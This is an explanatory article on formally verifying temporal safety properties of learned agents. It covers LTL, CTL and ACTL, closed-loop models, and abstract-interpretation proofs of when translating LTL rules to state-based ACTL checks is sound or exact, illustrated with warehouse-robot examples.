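# Verifying temporal safety of learned agents: from guarantees at states to guarantees about executions

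## Learned agents, their executions and temporal properties

Formal verification is the practice of proving that a system behaves as its specification requires. Engineers first applied it to circuits and conventional programs, and researchers now also apply it to learned agents. These are programs, usually deep neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A learned agent repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts, perhaps for hours, and many of its users' requirements concern the whole run. For example, a warehouse robot should never hit a shelf, and it should eventually return to its charging dock. Such requirements are temporal properties, meaning that whether they hold depends on how events unfold and not on any single moment.

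A verifier (a program that searches for such proofs) can often show that something holds for every possible future from a given state of the robot and its warehouse. The user wants to know whether each actual run obeys the rule. For many rules, but not all, these are the same question.

Each of the two ways of asking has a corresponding logic. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for reasoning about programs in 1977, describes one run at a time. Computation tree logic (CTL), which Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced in 1981, describes a state and the futures that branch from it. Researchers now apply both to neural agents.

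### The closed loop

A policy is a function from an agent's observations to its actions. The kind of verification discussed here starts after training, when the policy's weights are fixed. Because a policy only maps inputs to outputs, it has behaviour over time only when coupled to an environment, which describes how the world responds to each action.

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) define this coupling in a general form in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*. When the environment is in state x, the agent receives an observation o(x), which may leave out part of x, and its policy turns the observation into an action a. A transition relation τ maps x and a to a set τ(x, a) of possible next states. The environment moves to one of these states, and the cycle repeats.

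Once the policy is fixed, it determines the action at each step. For a policy π without memory, state x′ is a possible successor of state x exactly when x′ belongs to τ(x, π(o(x))), so the description no longer needs to include actions. The result is a transition system called the closed loop, which consists of a set of states, some of them initial, and transitions from each state to its possible successors.

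Because τ returns a set, a state may have many futures even if the agent is deterministic. For example, a person may or may not step into the aisle, or a wheel may slip by up to two centimetres. The set contains every outcome that the modeller is unwilling to rule out. Some policies also choose their actions at random, in which case the branching comes partly from the agent. Treating every outcome simply as possible discards its likelihood, which matters for random environments. The distinction between a state and the runs that start there matters only when there is branching, because each state has exactly one future if both the policy and the environment are deterministic.

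Many policies have memory. A recurrent network, for instance, carries a hidden state h from one step to the next, so the robot may turn left at a crossing on one occasion and right on another even though the warehouse looks the same. Hosseini and colleagues therefore take the pair (x, h) as the state of the whole system. The policy maps the observation and h to an action a and a new hidden state h′, and the closed loop moves from (x, h) to any (x′, h′) with x′ in τ(x, a). The state must include everything on which the possible next steps depend. Without h, it would not determine the possible futures, because these would also depend on the route by which the robot had arrived.

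### Executions, safety and liveness

An execution, or trace, is an infinite sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … in which each state follows from the one before it by an arrow of the closed loop. Real runs end, so *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) extends them by repeating the final state forever. *Temporal Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 2000) makes the corresponding change to the transition system by giving every state without a successor an arrow to itself. Without this convention, a state with no successor would have no executions, and any claim about "all executions from here" would be vacuously true of it.

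Specifications usually refer to states indirectly, through labels. A label is a yes-or-no fact about a state, such as "dock", "collision" or "carrying". A labelling function assigns to each state the set of labels that are true in it, and different states may have the same labels.

Alpern and Schneider define a property as a set of infinite sequences of states. The closed loop satisfies the property when every execution from an initial state belongs to this set.

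Informally, a safety property prohibits something bad. Formally, every sequence that violates the property has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, that cannot be extended to a sequence that satisfies it. For "the robot never collides", any finite run that ends in a collision is a bad prefix, because nothing the robot does later undoes the collision. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually. Formally, every finite sequence can be extended to one that satisfies the property. "The robot eventually docks" is a liveness property because a visit to the dock can be appended to any finite run.

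The closed loop determines whether a property holds, but not whether it is a safety or liveness property, because both definitions range over all sequences of states, including those the closed loop cannot produce. Suppose the warehouse has a pit from which the robot cannot climb out. After a fall the robot will never dock, but "eventually docks" is still a liveness property because the definition also covers the sequence in which the robot is in the pit and then at the dock.

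Many properties are neither pure safety nor pure liveness. Alpern and Schneider's example is "until", which combines a prohibition with a demand, and they prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The division is useful mainly because the proofs differ. One proves safety by finding an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, survives every step and excludes the bad event. One proves liveness by finding a quantity that keeps falling until the good event happens and cannot fall forever, such as the number of whole metres left to the dock.

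### Formulas about one execution

LTL formulas consist of labels, the connectives "not", "and", "or" and "implies", and a few temporal operators. In the table, p and q are labels, and each formula is true or false of one execution s₀, s₁, s₂, ….

| Formula | Name | True of the execution when | Robot example |
|---|---|---|---|
| X p | next | s₁ has p | X(not depot): after one step the robot is out of the depot |
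| G p | always | every state has p | G(not collision): the robot never collides |
| F p | eventually | some state has p | F dock: the robot docks at some point |
| p U q | until | some state has q, and every state before it has p | carrying U bay: the robot reaches the bay and carries its pallet all the way there |
| p W q | weak until | p U q holds, or every state has p | slow W clear: the robot drives slowly until the aisle is clear, and forever if it never is |
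| p V q | release | q holds up to and including the first state with p, or forever if p never comes | resting V gripped: the grip lasts up to and including the moment when the pallet rests on the shelf |

The difference between W and V is one time step. The formula "gripped W resting" lets the gripper open at the moment of contact, while "resting V gripped" requires the pallet to be both resting and gripped for one moment. Notation varies. Hosseini and colleagues write R for release, and Cousot and Cousot write V for the operator written W here.

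Formulas can be nested by replacing a label p with any formula φ, so that "sᵢ has p" becomes "the execution that starts at sᵢ satisfies φ". For example, G F dock is true when, at every point, the robot has a visit to the dock still to come, that is, when it docks infinitely often. F G dock is stronger because it requires the robot to stay docked from some point on.

A fuller example comes from Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey of the field. A robot moves around a building with two offices, a conference room and a break room. It must visit each office infinitely often, must never be in the conference room while that room is busy, and must visit the break room at least once. In the notation above this is

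G F office1 and G F office2 and G(busy implies not conference) and F break.

The clause about the conference room is a safety property and the others are liveness properties. More generally, when applied to plain labels, X, G, W and V give safety properties and F gives a liveness property. U combines the two, since p U q is equivalent to (p W q) and F q. It requires p to hold at every step before q first holds, and q to hold eventually.

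### Quantifying over the executions from a state

An LTL formula is true or false of a single execution. Many executions may start at the same state, so for a claim about a state we must also specify whether it covers all of them or at least one. CTL does this with two quantifiers. A φ is true at a state when every execution from that state satisfies φ, and E φ is true when at least one does. For example, A G(not collision) means that the robot will avoid collisions whatever the environment does, and E F dock means that it docks in at least one possible execution.

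CTL allows a temporal operator only directly after A or E. Pairs such as AG, AF and EF therefore act as single operators, and the formula inside each pair is again a claim about states. This rules out A(F G dock) but allows AF AG dock, which has a different meaning because of the extra A. AF AG dock requires every execution to reach a state from which all futures stay at the dock, whereas A(F G dock) only requires each execution itself to stay at the dock from some point on.

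ACTL is the fragment of CTL that uses A but never E, and applies "not" only to labels. Without the restriction on "not", formulas could express E through negation. For example, "not AF dock" is true at exactly the states where EG(not dock) is true, which are the states from which some execution avoids the dock forever.

E is used for a different kind of claim, about what is possible. AF dock means that every run eventually docks, while AG EF dock means that docking remains possible from every reachable state. Neither formula implies the other. For example, a robot may wait at a gate in front of the dock while the environment, at each step, either opens the gate, in which case the robot drives in and stays, or keeps it shut. AG EF dock is true because the robot can still dock from every state it can reach, but AF dock is false because in one execution the gate stays shut forever. Conversely,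 a robot that always docks once, then leaves and can never return, satisfies AF dock at the start but not AG EF dock.

No LTL formula can express that docking remains possible. If we remove the arrow from the gate to the dock, the only execution left from the gate is the one that waits forever, which was already an execution of the original system. Any LTL formula true of all executions before the removal is therefore true of all executions after it, whereas AG EF dock was true before and is now false. There are also LTL formulas that CTL cannot express, the standard example being F G dock. The two logics therefore have incomparable expressive powers, as Giacobazzi and Ranzato say in *Incompleteness of States w.r.t. Traces in Model Checking*. Rules that each run has to obey do not concern possibility, so for them the natural comparison is between LTL and ACTL.

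### The two-aisle robot

A small example shows the difference between a claim about all futures of a state and a claim about each execution. A robot starts at a depot between two aisles. The north aisle holds food and the south aisle holds pesticides, so the site manager wants no run to include both. A traffic controller, which is part of the environment, sends the robot into one of the aisles, and the trained policy then keeps it there forever. The closed loop has three states (depot, north and south), each labeled with its own name. It has transitions from depot to north, from depot to south, and from north and south each back to itself.

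From the depot there are exactly two executions:

- depot, north, north, north, …
- depot, south, south, south, …

An execution visits both aisles when it satisfies F north and F south. The manager's rule is the negation of this:

G(not north) or G(not south).

It is a safety property, and its bad prefixes are the finite runs that visit both aisles. This agrees with Alpern and Schneider's general result that the union of two safety properties is a safety property.

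Both executions obey the rule. The one that goes north never visits the south aisle and so satisfies the second half of the formula; the one that goes south satisfies the first half. Hence A(G(not north) or G(not south)) is true at the depot. This formula is not in ACTL, since its one A stands in front of the "or" and not in front of each G. Moving the quantifier inwards gives an ACTL formula:

AG(not north) or AG(not south).

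This formula is false at the depot, because one execution goes north, so AG(not north) fails, and the other goes south, so AG(not south) fails. Under a single A, different executions can satisfy different halves, but with an A on each half, the same half must hold on every execution. At the depot the environment has not yet chosen the aisle, so neither half does. One step later the ACTL formula is true, because no future from the north aisle leads south and no future from the south aisle leads north.

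Nothing is wrong with the policy here, and more training would not change the verdict. The same effect occurs with properties other than safety properties. Giacobazzi and Ranzato discuss a two-state example from Cousot and Cousot in which the rule is "p forever, or q forever from some point on". An execution either stays forever in the initial state, where p holds, or moves at some point to the other state, where q holds, and remains there. Every execution satisfies the rule, yet the state-by-state check rejects the initial state. Such a check can wrongly reject a state, but it never accepts one from which some execution breaks the rule.

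### Testing executions and reasoning from states

One way to check whether a learned agent obeys a rule is to run it, in simulation or in its physical environment, and examine the resulting executions. These are the kind of runs the user cares about, but a tester can only examine a limited number of them, and each is finite. A finite run can refute "never collides" by containing a collision, but it can't confirm that the agent will never collide. A run that reaches the dock confirms "eventually docks", but a run that hasn't reached it yet doesn't refute the property, however long the tester waits. A targeted search for a violating run, which Manganaris and colleagues discuss under the name of falsification, finds bugs more efficiently but proves nothing if it finds no violation.

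Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, explain why this limitation is serious for trained policies. Neural policies can fail under rare conditions, and testing alone cannot rule such failures out. They also point out that a policy influences which states it will meet. A small error takes the robot somewhere slightly different, where it may make another, so a policy that is robust at each single step can still end in a violation after a long run. Checks of single decisions do not catch this. In one of their examples, a policy steers by lidar, and the check is that it never picks "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, for any sensor reading within a given noise bound. Existing tools for neural networks can prove this without a model of the environment, but without such a model the proof does not establish where the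 robot will be fifty steps later.

A verifier for the closed loop has to cover all executions but cannot list them. If every state has two successors, there are over a million possible paths of twenty steps from a single starting state, even though the number of states stays the same. Verifiers therefore usually work with sets of states, such as those reachable after one step, after two steps and so on, or those from which every future avoids a collision. For neural agents, these sets are regions of a continuous space, and the verifier computes with approximations of them. Hosseini and colleagues show that no algorithm can decide every case for formulas without a time bound, even for the piecewise-linear systems they study.

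The two-aisle robot shows how both testing and state-by-state checking can give the wrong answer. In a thousand test runs from the depot, the robot will go north in some and south in others, without violating the rule. If the warehouse is changed slightly so that, on average, one run in ten thousand sends the robot from the south aisle back to the depot and then north, the rule becomes false, but a thousand independent runs will miss the fault about nine times in ten. The state-by-state check of AG(not north) or AG(not south) correctly rejects the changed warehouse, but it also rejects the original, where the rule holds.

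## From all futures of a state to one execution

At the depot, the state-by-state check rejects the manager's rule even though both executions obey it. Approving a robot that sometimes breaks its rule would be a worse mistake, but the check never does this if the model and the formula meet a few conditions. The proof comes from abstract interpretation, a theory Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for replacing exact objects with simpler ones while controlling the direction of the error.

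The rule of signs is a small example. "Negative times positive is negative" gives the sign of −3 × 5 without multiplying. For −1 + 1 the signs are not enough. The sum of a negative and a positive number can have any sign, so the only safe answer is "unknown", which is less informative than the exact sum but not wrong. Cousot and Cousot treat temporal logic in the same way, with sets of executions as the exact objects and sets of states as the simpler ones.

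### The universal abstraction and its companion

Let M be the set of all executions of the closed loop, from any starting state, and let M(s) be the set of those that start at s. An LTL formula φ picks out a set T of sequences, the ones that satisfy it. The universal abstraction α maps T to a set of states:

α(T) = the states s for which every execution in M(s) belongs to T.

Its companion γ, the concretization, maps a set of states S back to executions:

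γ(S) = the executions in M whose first state belongs to S.

In the two-aisle warehouse, let T be the set of sequences that satisfy G(not south). The south aisle is not in α(T), and neither is the depot, because one of the depot's two executions goes south, so α(T) = {north}. γ({north}) contains only the execution north, north, north, …. γ(α(T)) therefore omits depot, north, north, …, which satisfies the formula but starts in the same state as an execution that does not.

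The two maps form a Galois connection. This means that for every set of states S and every set of sequences T,

S ⊆ α(T) exactly when γ(S) ⊆ T.

To prove it, it is enough to spell out both sides. The left side means that each state in S has all its executions in T. The right side means that all executions starting in S are in T. These are the same condition. (The textbook definition reads "α(x) ≤ y exactly when x ≤ γ(y)". Cousot and Cousot use it with ≤ read as ⊇, so that the less precise of two sets is the smaller one. Approving too few executions is the cautious error here.)

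Setting S = α(T) gives γ(α(T)) ⊆ T, so going from executions to states and back can lose executions but never adds any outside T. The set α(T) is the largest set of states whose executions all lie in T. Going from states to executions and back returns the original set, α(γ(S)) = S, but only because every state has at least one execution, which the self-loops on dead-end states ensure.

The set γ(α(T)) contains the executions whose first state satisfies A φ. The quantifier A therefore excludes every execution that starts in the same state as a violating execution.

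### Why LTL turns into ACTL

Applying α once, to the set of sequences for the whole formula, gives exactly the states where A φ is true. This is the answer the user wants, but computing it requires handling sets of executions. A verifier that handles only sets of states must instead evaluate the formula from the innermost subformulas outward, and it needs a counterpart for each LTL operator that takes sets of states and returns a set of states.

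Let f be an operator on sets of executions, such as X. Its natural counterpart on sets of states maps S to α(f(γ(S))). It takes all executions from states in S, applies f, and keeps the states whose executions all lie in the result. *An Abstract Interpretation Perspective on Linear vs. Branching Time* (Ranzato and Tapparo, 2005) calls this the best correct approximation of f. A state-level counterpart g is sound if all executions from states in g(S) lie in f(γ(S)), that is, if γ(g(S)) ⊆ f(γ(S)). By the Galois connection, this is equivalent to g(S) ⊆ α(f(γ(S))), so the best correct approximation includes every state that a sound counterpart can return.

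The set X(γ(S)) contains the sequences that, after one step, continue as an execution starting in S. A state s is therefore in α(X(γ(S))) when every execution from s has its second state in S. Every state has an execution starting from it, so each successor of s is the second state of some execution from s. Hence s is in α(X(γ(S))) exactly when all its successors are in S, which is the definition of AX.

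The other operators work the same way. In the table, P and Q are sets of states.

| LTL operator | The best counterpart returns the states s such that | ACTL operator |
|---|---|---|
| X P | all successors of s are in P | AX P |
| G P | every execution from s stays in P forever | AG P |
| F P | every execution from s reaches P | AF P |
| P U Q | every execution from s reaches Q and is in P at every step before that | A(P U Q) |
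| P W Q | every execution from s is in P at every step before it first reaches Q, and forever if it never does | A(P W Q) |
| P V Q | every execution from s is in Q up to and including its first state in P, and forever if it never reaches P | A(P V Q) |
| P and Q | s is in both sets | P and Q |
| P or Q | s is in at least one of the sets | P or Q |

"And" and "or" need no quantifier, because whether an execution belongs to γ(P) or to γ(Q) depends only on its first state.

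The translation then puts A in front of every temporal operator. F G dock becomes AF AG dock, and G(not north) or G(not south) becomes AG(not north) or AG(not south). Cousot and Cousot derived these counterparts for a larger language that can also refer to the past. Ranzato and Tapparo point out that for LTL the result is exactly ACTL.

Each counterpart is the best possible for the set of states it receives, but a chain of them can still lose precision because each stage passes on only the states, not the executions they came from. For the manager's rule, applying α once returns all three states of the warehouse, while calculating operator by operator returns only the two aisles.

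Equivalent LTL formulas can also have translations that are not equivalent. In LTL, "slow W clear" is equivalent to "G slow or (slow U clear)", and their translations are "A(slow W clear)" and "AG slow or A(slow U clear)". Suppose the robot moves slowly behind a person who may or may not leave the aisle, and speeds up once the aisle is clear. The first translation is true. The second is false, because "AG slow" fails if the robot speeds up in some executions, and "A(slow U clear)" fails if the aisle never clears in another. Both translations are sound, so the verifier can use the one that accepts more without losing soundness.

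### Soundness, by induction on the formula

Let φ_A be the ACTL formula that the translation produces from φ. We claim that if φ_A is true at a state s, then every execution from s satisfies φ. Giacobazzi and Ranzato note that abstract interpretation guarantees this by construction, but a direct proof shows where each condition is used. We use induction on the structure of φ, assuming that the claim holds for the parts of φ at all states. Let s₀, s₁, s₂, … be any execution with s₀ = s.

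- If φ is a label or a negated label, its truth depends only on s₀, so φ_A and φ agree.
- If φ is "ψ and χ", both ψ_A and χ_A are true at s₀. By assumption the execution satisfies both ψ and χ.
- If φ is "ψ or χ", at least one of ψ_A and χ_A is true at s₀, say ψ_A. By assumption the execution satisfies ψ, and so it satisfies "ψ or χ".
- If φ is X ψ, then AX ψ_A is true at s₀, so ψ_A is true at its successor s₁. The execution that starts at s₁ satisfies ψ by assumption, and the whole execution therefore satisfies X ψ.
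- If φ is ψ U χ, then A(ψ_A U χ_A) gives a position k on this execution such that χ_A is true at s_k and ψ_A is true at every state before it. By assumption the execution from s_k satisfies χ, and the execution from each earlier state satisfies ψ.
- If φ is ψ V χ, consider a position n such that the execution from s_i fails ψ for every i < n. Release requires χ there. By assumption ψ_A is false at all those earlier states, since otherwise the execution from one of them would satisfy ψ. So A(ψ_A V χ_A) requires χ_A at s_n, and the execution from s_n satisfies χ.

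The remaining operators can be written using these. F ψ is "true U ψ", G ψ is "false V ψ", and ψ W χ is "χ V (ψ or χ)".

The argument repeatedly uses the fact that the part of an execution from s_k onwards is itself an execution starting at s_k. A guarantee about all futures of s_k therefore covers the future that actually follows.

The two-aisle robot illustrates the simplest cases. AX(not depot) is true at the depot because both of its successors are aisles, so every execution from there has left the depot after one step. For AG(not south), a verifier looks for the largest set of states that excludes the south aisle and has no arrows leading out of it. It starts with {depot, north}, removes the depot because it has an arrow to the south aisle, and is left with {north}. An execution that starts in this set is still in it after every step, so it never visits the south aisle.

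If AF AG dock is true at a state, every execution from that state satisfies F G dock. Suppose a robot starts at an entrance and goes either straight to the dock, where it stays, or to a bend, from which it can only go to the dock. The inner formula AG dock is true only at the dock. To check AF, the verifier starts with that state and repeatedly adds states whose successors are all already in the set. It adds the bend and then the entrance, so AF AG dock is true at the entrance. Now consider the execution entrance, bend, dock, dock, …. By AF, it reaches a state where AG dock is true, here at the third position. By AG, every execution from that state stays at the dock, including the rest of this one, so the whole execution satisfies F G dock. If the robot could also wait at the entrance indefinitely, the entrance would be one of its own successors, and the verifier could never add it.

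### What the state has to contain

The proof requires the rest of a run from s_k to be one of the model's executions from s_k. This fails if the real agent remembers something the model's state leaves out.

Suppose a recurrent policy turns left at a crossing on its first visit and right on its second. The left aisle leads back to the crossing, and the right turn leads to a staircase. If an engineer builds the model from positions alone, clearing the network's hidden state before computing each move, the model's only transition from the crossing is to the left aisle. The model therefore loops forever and satisfies AG(not stairs), but the robot turns right on its second visit and reaches the stairs. If the model includes the hidden state, the two visits to the crossing are different states, and the second has a transition to the stairs.

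The description of initial states should also include the hidden state. A proof that assumes the hidden state is cleared at the start covers only runs that begin that way. If the staff pause the robot and restart it without clearing the hidden state, the new run may begin with a combination of position and hidden state that the proof doesn't cover.

For an agent built on a language model, the memory is mostly text. A user might tell a coding agent to delete the old data once the tests pass. Forty messages later, the tests pass and the agent deletes the data. A second agent with the same model and files, but without that instruction, leaves the data in place. If a state records only the files and the latest test result, both agents are in the same state when the tests pass.

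In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) treat a tool-using agent's whole transcript (every prompt, tool call and reply so far) as its natural state. Because the transcript can grow without bound, they replace it with a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has write access. They can leave out the rest because they do not try to predict what the language model will do. A filter sets which tool calls are permitted for each combination of facts, and the analysis covers every permitted call, whatever in the transcript prompts it.

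The remaining condition is that, given the recorded facts and the tool call, the rest of the transcript must not help predict what the environment does next. If the model records a call only as "delete", without the path, the same call in the same state may remove either a scratch file or a database. Baheri and Wei therefore require the state to include anything that affects the outcome but is missing from the description of the action.

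### Where "not" may stand

The proof handles negated labels but cannot be extended to negated temporal formulas. The induction shows that truth at a state carries over to the executions from that state. Handling negation would require falsity to carry over too, and it does not always do so. When AF dock is false at a state, at least one execution from that state never docks, but others may dock.

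In the example of the robot at the gate, the environment may open the gate or keep it shut. The rule "not F dock" means that the robot must never enter the dock. Putting A in front of F gives "not AF dock", which is true at the gate because the gate may stay shut forever. The check therefore passes, even though in other executions the gate opens and the robot breaks the rule by entering the dock.

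We can fix this by pushing "not" inwards before translating. "Not F ψ" is equivalent to "G not ψ", "not G ψ" to "F not ψ", and "not X ψ" to "X not ψ". "Not (ψ U χ)" becomes "(not ψ) V (not χ)". "Not (ψ and χ)" becomes "(not ψ) or (not χ)", and "not (ψ or χ)" becomes "(not ψ) and (not χ)". Every LTL formula has an equivalent in which "not" applies only to labels, so this restriction does not limit what a user can specify. In the gate example, the rule becomes G(not dock), and its translation AG(not dock) is correctly false at the gate.

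"Implies" needs care because it hides a negation. The rule "F alarm implies F stop" means that if the alarm ever sounds, the robot stops at some point. The careless translation is "AF alarm implies AF stop". In any warehouse where the alarm might never sound, AF alarm is false at the start, so the implication is automatically true, even for a robot that ignores alarms. The correct method is to rewrite the rule as "G(not alarm) or F stop" and then translate that to "AG(not alarm) or AF stop", which is false for the robot that ignores alarms.

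Cousot and Cousot's calculation shows the general reason. The universal abstraction maps "not φ" to the set of states from which no execution satisfies φ. Computing this set requires the existential path quantifier E, which ACTL lacks.

### Executions missing from the model

Everything so far concerns the model's executions, but a user cares about the robot's, so the model has to contain every execution of the robot.

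Suppose the robot passes a shelf with three centimetres to spare. The model allows a wheel to slip by up to two centimetres, and AG(not collision) is true in the model. On a wet floor the wheel slips by four centimetres, and the robot hits the shelf. The proof is correct, but it covers only executions in which the wheel slips by at most two centimetres.

The opposite error does not affect soundness. If the model allows six centimetres of slip and the property still holds on all its executions, it holds on the real ones too, since they are among them. However, the verifier may reject a robot that would have been safe. The same asymmetry appears in Baheri and Wei's analysis, which needs a list of the possible next states for each tool call. The guarantee still holds if a list includes extra states, but not if it omits a possible one. They treat the lists as prior knowledge about what a tool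 can return. Logs alone could not supply this knowledge, since they contain only outcomes that have already occurred.

The model can use different states from the robot's, as long as each real execution has a matching path with the same relevant labels. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) applies this to a system without a known model. A neural network compresses each state into a smaller space, which the method divides into cells. If all paths from a cell satisfy an LTL formula, then so does every real trajectory that starts in that cell. The proof again handles each operator in turn, and it requires the model to have a path that matches each real trajectory at every step. Merging states into cells can add paths that match no real execution, which makes the analysis less precise but does not affect soundness.

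### Guarantees that something is possible

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods for agents built on language models, presents both AG and EF as standard uses of CTL. Only guarantees of the AG kind hold for each execution.

Suppose a closed loop has two states, work and reset. From work, the system can stay in work or move to reset, and from reset it returns to work. The property "reset is always possible", written AG EF reset, is true at both states. Yet, as with the robot at the gate, one execution stays in work forever and never reaches reset.

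This formula is easy to check by working with states. *From Linear Time to Branching Time* (2005) writes it as one fixed-point calculation inside another. The inner calculation starts with the reset states and adds any state with at least one successor already in the set. The outer one finds the largest part of the result that no arrow leaves. Here the inner calculation starts with {reset} and adds work, and no arrow leaves the resulting set. The calculation for AF reset would add work only if all its successors were already in the set, but work is its own successor, so it is never added.

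The soundness proof fails at the same place, because it needs a guarantee about the execution being examined, and EF reset may be true because of a different one. Adding AG in front does not help. In the run where the system works forever, a reset is always one step away, but the system always takes the other transition. An assumption about how the system chooses, for example that it cannot refuse the same option forever, would rule out this run, but AG EF reset contains no such assumption.

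A claim with E also reverses the condition on the model. Suppose the engineers do not know whether the reset button works while the robot's arm is moving. A model built for claims with A includes both outcomes, so EF reset may be true in the model even if the real button does nothing. For claims with E, an extra transition can create a false guarantee, while a missing one can only lead the verifier to reject a true claim. To check both "never collides" and "can always be reset" on an uncertain system, the engineers therefore need one model with every transition that might occur and another with only the transitions they know to be available.

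## Which temporal operators survive the translation exactly

The translation from LTL to ACTL is sound, but the translated formula can reject a state whose executions all obey the rule. For many rules, though, the translation is exact. "Never collide" becomes AG(not collision), which is true at exactly the states from which no execution collides, so a rejection means that a collision is possible. But "AG(not north) or AG(not south)" can reject a state even when every execution from it avoids at least one of north and south. Whether the translation is exact depends on which operators the formula contains and what they are applied to.

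### Exactness of a single operator

Take an operator f on sets of executions, such as G, and its state-level counterpart g, here AG. There are two ways to get from a set of sequences T to a set of states. The first applies f and then the universal abstraction α, which gives the states whose executions all lie in f(T). The second applies α first and then g. Soundness says that the second result is contained in the first. The abstraction is complete, or exact, for f if the two results are equal for every T and in every closed loop:

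α(f(T)) = g(α(T)).

For G, this means that A(G φ) is equivalent to AG(A φ) for every LTL formula φ. Ranzato and Tapparo point out that exactness depends only on the abstraction. If any counterpart g of f achieves equality, then the best correct approximation of f does too, so if the best correct approximation isn't exact, no other choice of g will be.

In the table, a state condition is a claim whose truth depends only on the current state, such as a label or a combination of labels. A path formula is any LTL formula, and its truth may depend on the rest of the execution.

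| Operator | Exact on state conditions | Exact on all path formulas | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ and χ | yes | yes | All executions satisfy both parts exactly when all satisfy φ and all satisfy χ |
| X φ | yes | yes | Any execution from a successor of s becomes an execution from s if we put s in front |
| G φ | yes | yes | Any execution from a state reachable from s is the end of some execution from s |
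| φ or χ | yes | no, but yes if φ or χ is a state condition | Different executions can satisfy different sides |
| F φ | yes | no | φ can become true on one execution at a state from which another execution violates it |
| φ U χ | yes | no, but yes if χ is a state condition | It includes F, since F χ is "true U χ" |
| φ W χ | yes | no, but yes if χ is a state condition | Executions through the same state can differ on whether χ has begun |
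| φ V χ | yes | no, but yes if φ is a state condition | Executions through the same state can differ on whether φ has released χ |

The answers in the first column follow directly from the definitions. ACTL defines AF p as true where every execution satisfies F p, and likewise for the other temporal operators, while "or" between two state conditions is itself a state condition. "F dock" and "carrying U bay" therefore translate exactly. The translation can lose precision only when one operator is applied to the result of another.

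The proofs for X and G use splicing, which means following one execution up to some state and then continuing with any other execution from that state. Suppose every execution from s satisfies X φ. Let s′ be any successor of s, and let ρ be any execution from s′. The sequence s, ρ is an execution from s, so it satisfies X φ, which means ρ satisfies φ. Since ρ was arbitrary, A φ is true at s′, and since s′ was arbitrary, AX(A φ) is true at s. For G, suppose every execution from s satisfies G φ. Let s′ be any state reachable from s, let ρ be any execution from s′, and splice ρ onto a path from s to s′. The result satisfies G φ, so ρ satisfies φ.

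Splicing also proves the partial result for until. Suppose every execution from s satisfies φ U q, where q is a state condition. Let s′ be a state on one of these executions before q first holds, and let ρ be any execution from s′. The spliced execution, which reaches s′ and then follows ρ, also satisfies φ U q. Since q does not hold at s′ or earlier, φ must hold at s′ along ρ. Hence A φ is true at every such s′, and A((A φ) U q) is true at s. If q were a path formula, this argument would fail, because q could hold at s′ on one execution and not on another.

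### One source of loss

"Or" accounts for every "no" in the table. Each temporal operator has an unfolding, which separates what it requires now from what it requires after one step:

- G φ is equivalent to "φ and X G φ".
- φ U χ is equivalent to "χ or (φ and X(φ U χ))".
- φ W χ is equivalent to "χ or (φ and X(φ W χ))".
- φ V χ is equivalent to "χ and (φ or X(φ V χ))".

The unfolding of G contains no "or". One side of the "or" is χ in the unfoldings of U and W, and φ in the unfolding of V. These are the arguments that have to be state conditions.

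Cousot and Cousot proved that "or" is exact when at least one side is a state condition. If a state condition q is true at s, it is true on every execution from s, and so is "q or χ". If q is false at s, "q or χ" holds on every execution only if χ does. Either way, when "q or χ" holds on every execution from s, one of its sides holds on all of them. They used this result to build a language in which reasoning about sets of executions gives the same answers as reasoning about sets of states. The language contains state conditions, "and", X, fixed points (sets that a repeated calculation reaches and no longer changes), and "or" with a state condition on at least one side.

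This gives a quick test. The rule "whenever the alarm sounds, the robot later stops" is G(not alarm or F stop). G is exact on anything, the "or" has a label on its left, and F applies to a label, so AG(not alarm or AF stop) is an exact translation. The patrol rule from the survey by Manganaris and colleagues passes as well. Its translation is

AG AF office1 and AG AF office2 and AG(not busy or not conference) and AF break,

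and a verifier that rejects it has found a robot that can break the rule.

A formula that fails the test may still have an exact translation. For example, F F dock fails the test because it applies F to a path formula, but its translation, AF AF dock, is exact because both it and A(F F dock) are equivalent to AF dock. The table covers how an operator behaves over all possible arguments, and an operator that isn't exact for all of them can still be exact for some.

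### Four lossy formulas

The smallest example of the loss at "or" is "X north or X south", evaluated at the depot of the two-aisle warehouse. Both executions are in an aisle after one step, so both satisfy the formula. The translation "AX north or AX south" is false because the depot has a successor in each aisle. The loss is easy to avoid by rewriting the formula as the equivalent X(north or south), whose translation AX(north or south) is true at the depot. This version evaluates the "or" one step later, when the robot is already in an aisle.

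The second example involves F. Suppose a robot waits at its dock until a controller calls it, which may never happen. After a call, it makes one trip through an aisle, returns, and stays at the dock forever. The closed loop has three states:

- waiting, with the label "dock" and arrows to itself and to trip
- trip, without the label "dock" and with an arrow to retired
- retired, with the label "dock" and an arrow to itself

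Every execution from waiting satisfies F G dock. If the call never comes, the robot is always docked, and if it comes, the robot is docked for good two steps later. But the translation, AF AG dock, is false at waiting. The inner formula AG dock is true only at retired, because the robot can still leave the dock from waiting. To evaluate AF, the verifier starts with {retired} and adds trip, whose only successor is retired. It can't add waiting, because waiting is one of its own successors. On the execution that waits forever, G dock is true from the beginning, but AG dock is never true, because the call could still come.

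The third example is the two-state system that Giacobazzi and Ranzato discuss, with the formula "G p or F G q". State 1 has label p and arrows to itself and to state 2, and state 2 has label q and an arrow to itself. AG p is true at neither state, because state 1 has an arrow to state 2, where p is false. AF AG q is true only at state 2, because the system may stay in state 1 forever. The state-by-state calculation therefore gives {2}. The loss comes entirely from "or", because applying F to a path formula causes none in this system, where A(F G q) is also true only at state 2.

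In this case, we can check the stronger formula "p W G q" instead. It implies "G p or F G q", because any execution that satisfies it has p forever or reaches a point from which q holds forever. Its translation, A(p W AG q), is true at both states, so by soundness every execution satisfies "p W G q" and therefore the original formula. When a check fails, an engineer can look for a stronger formula that the agent satisfies and that passes the state-by-state check.

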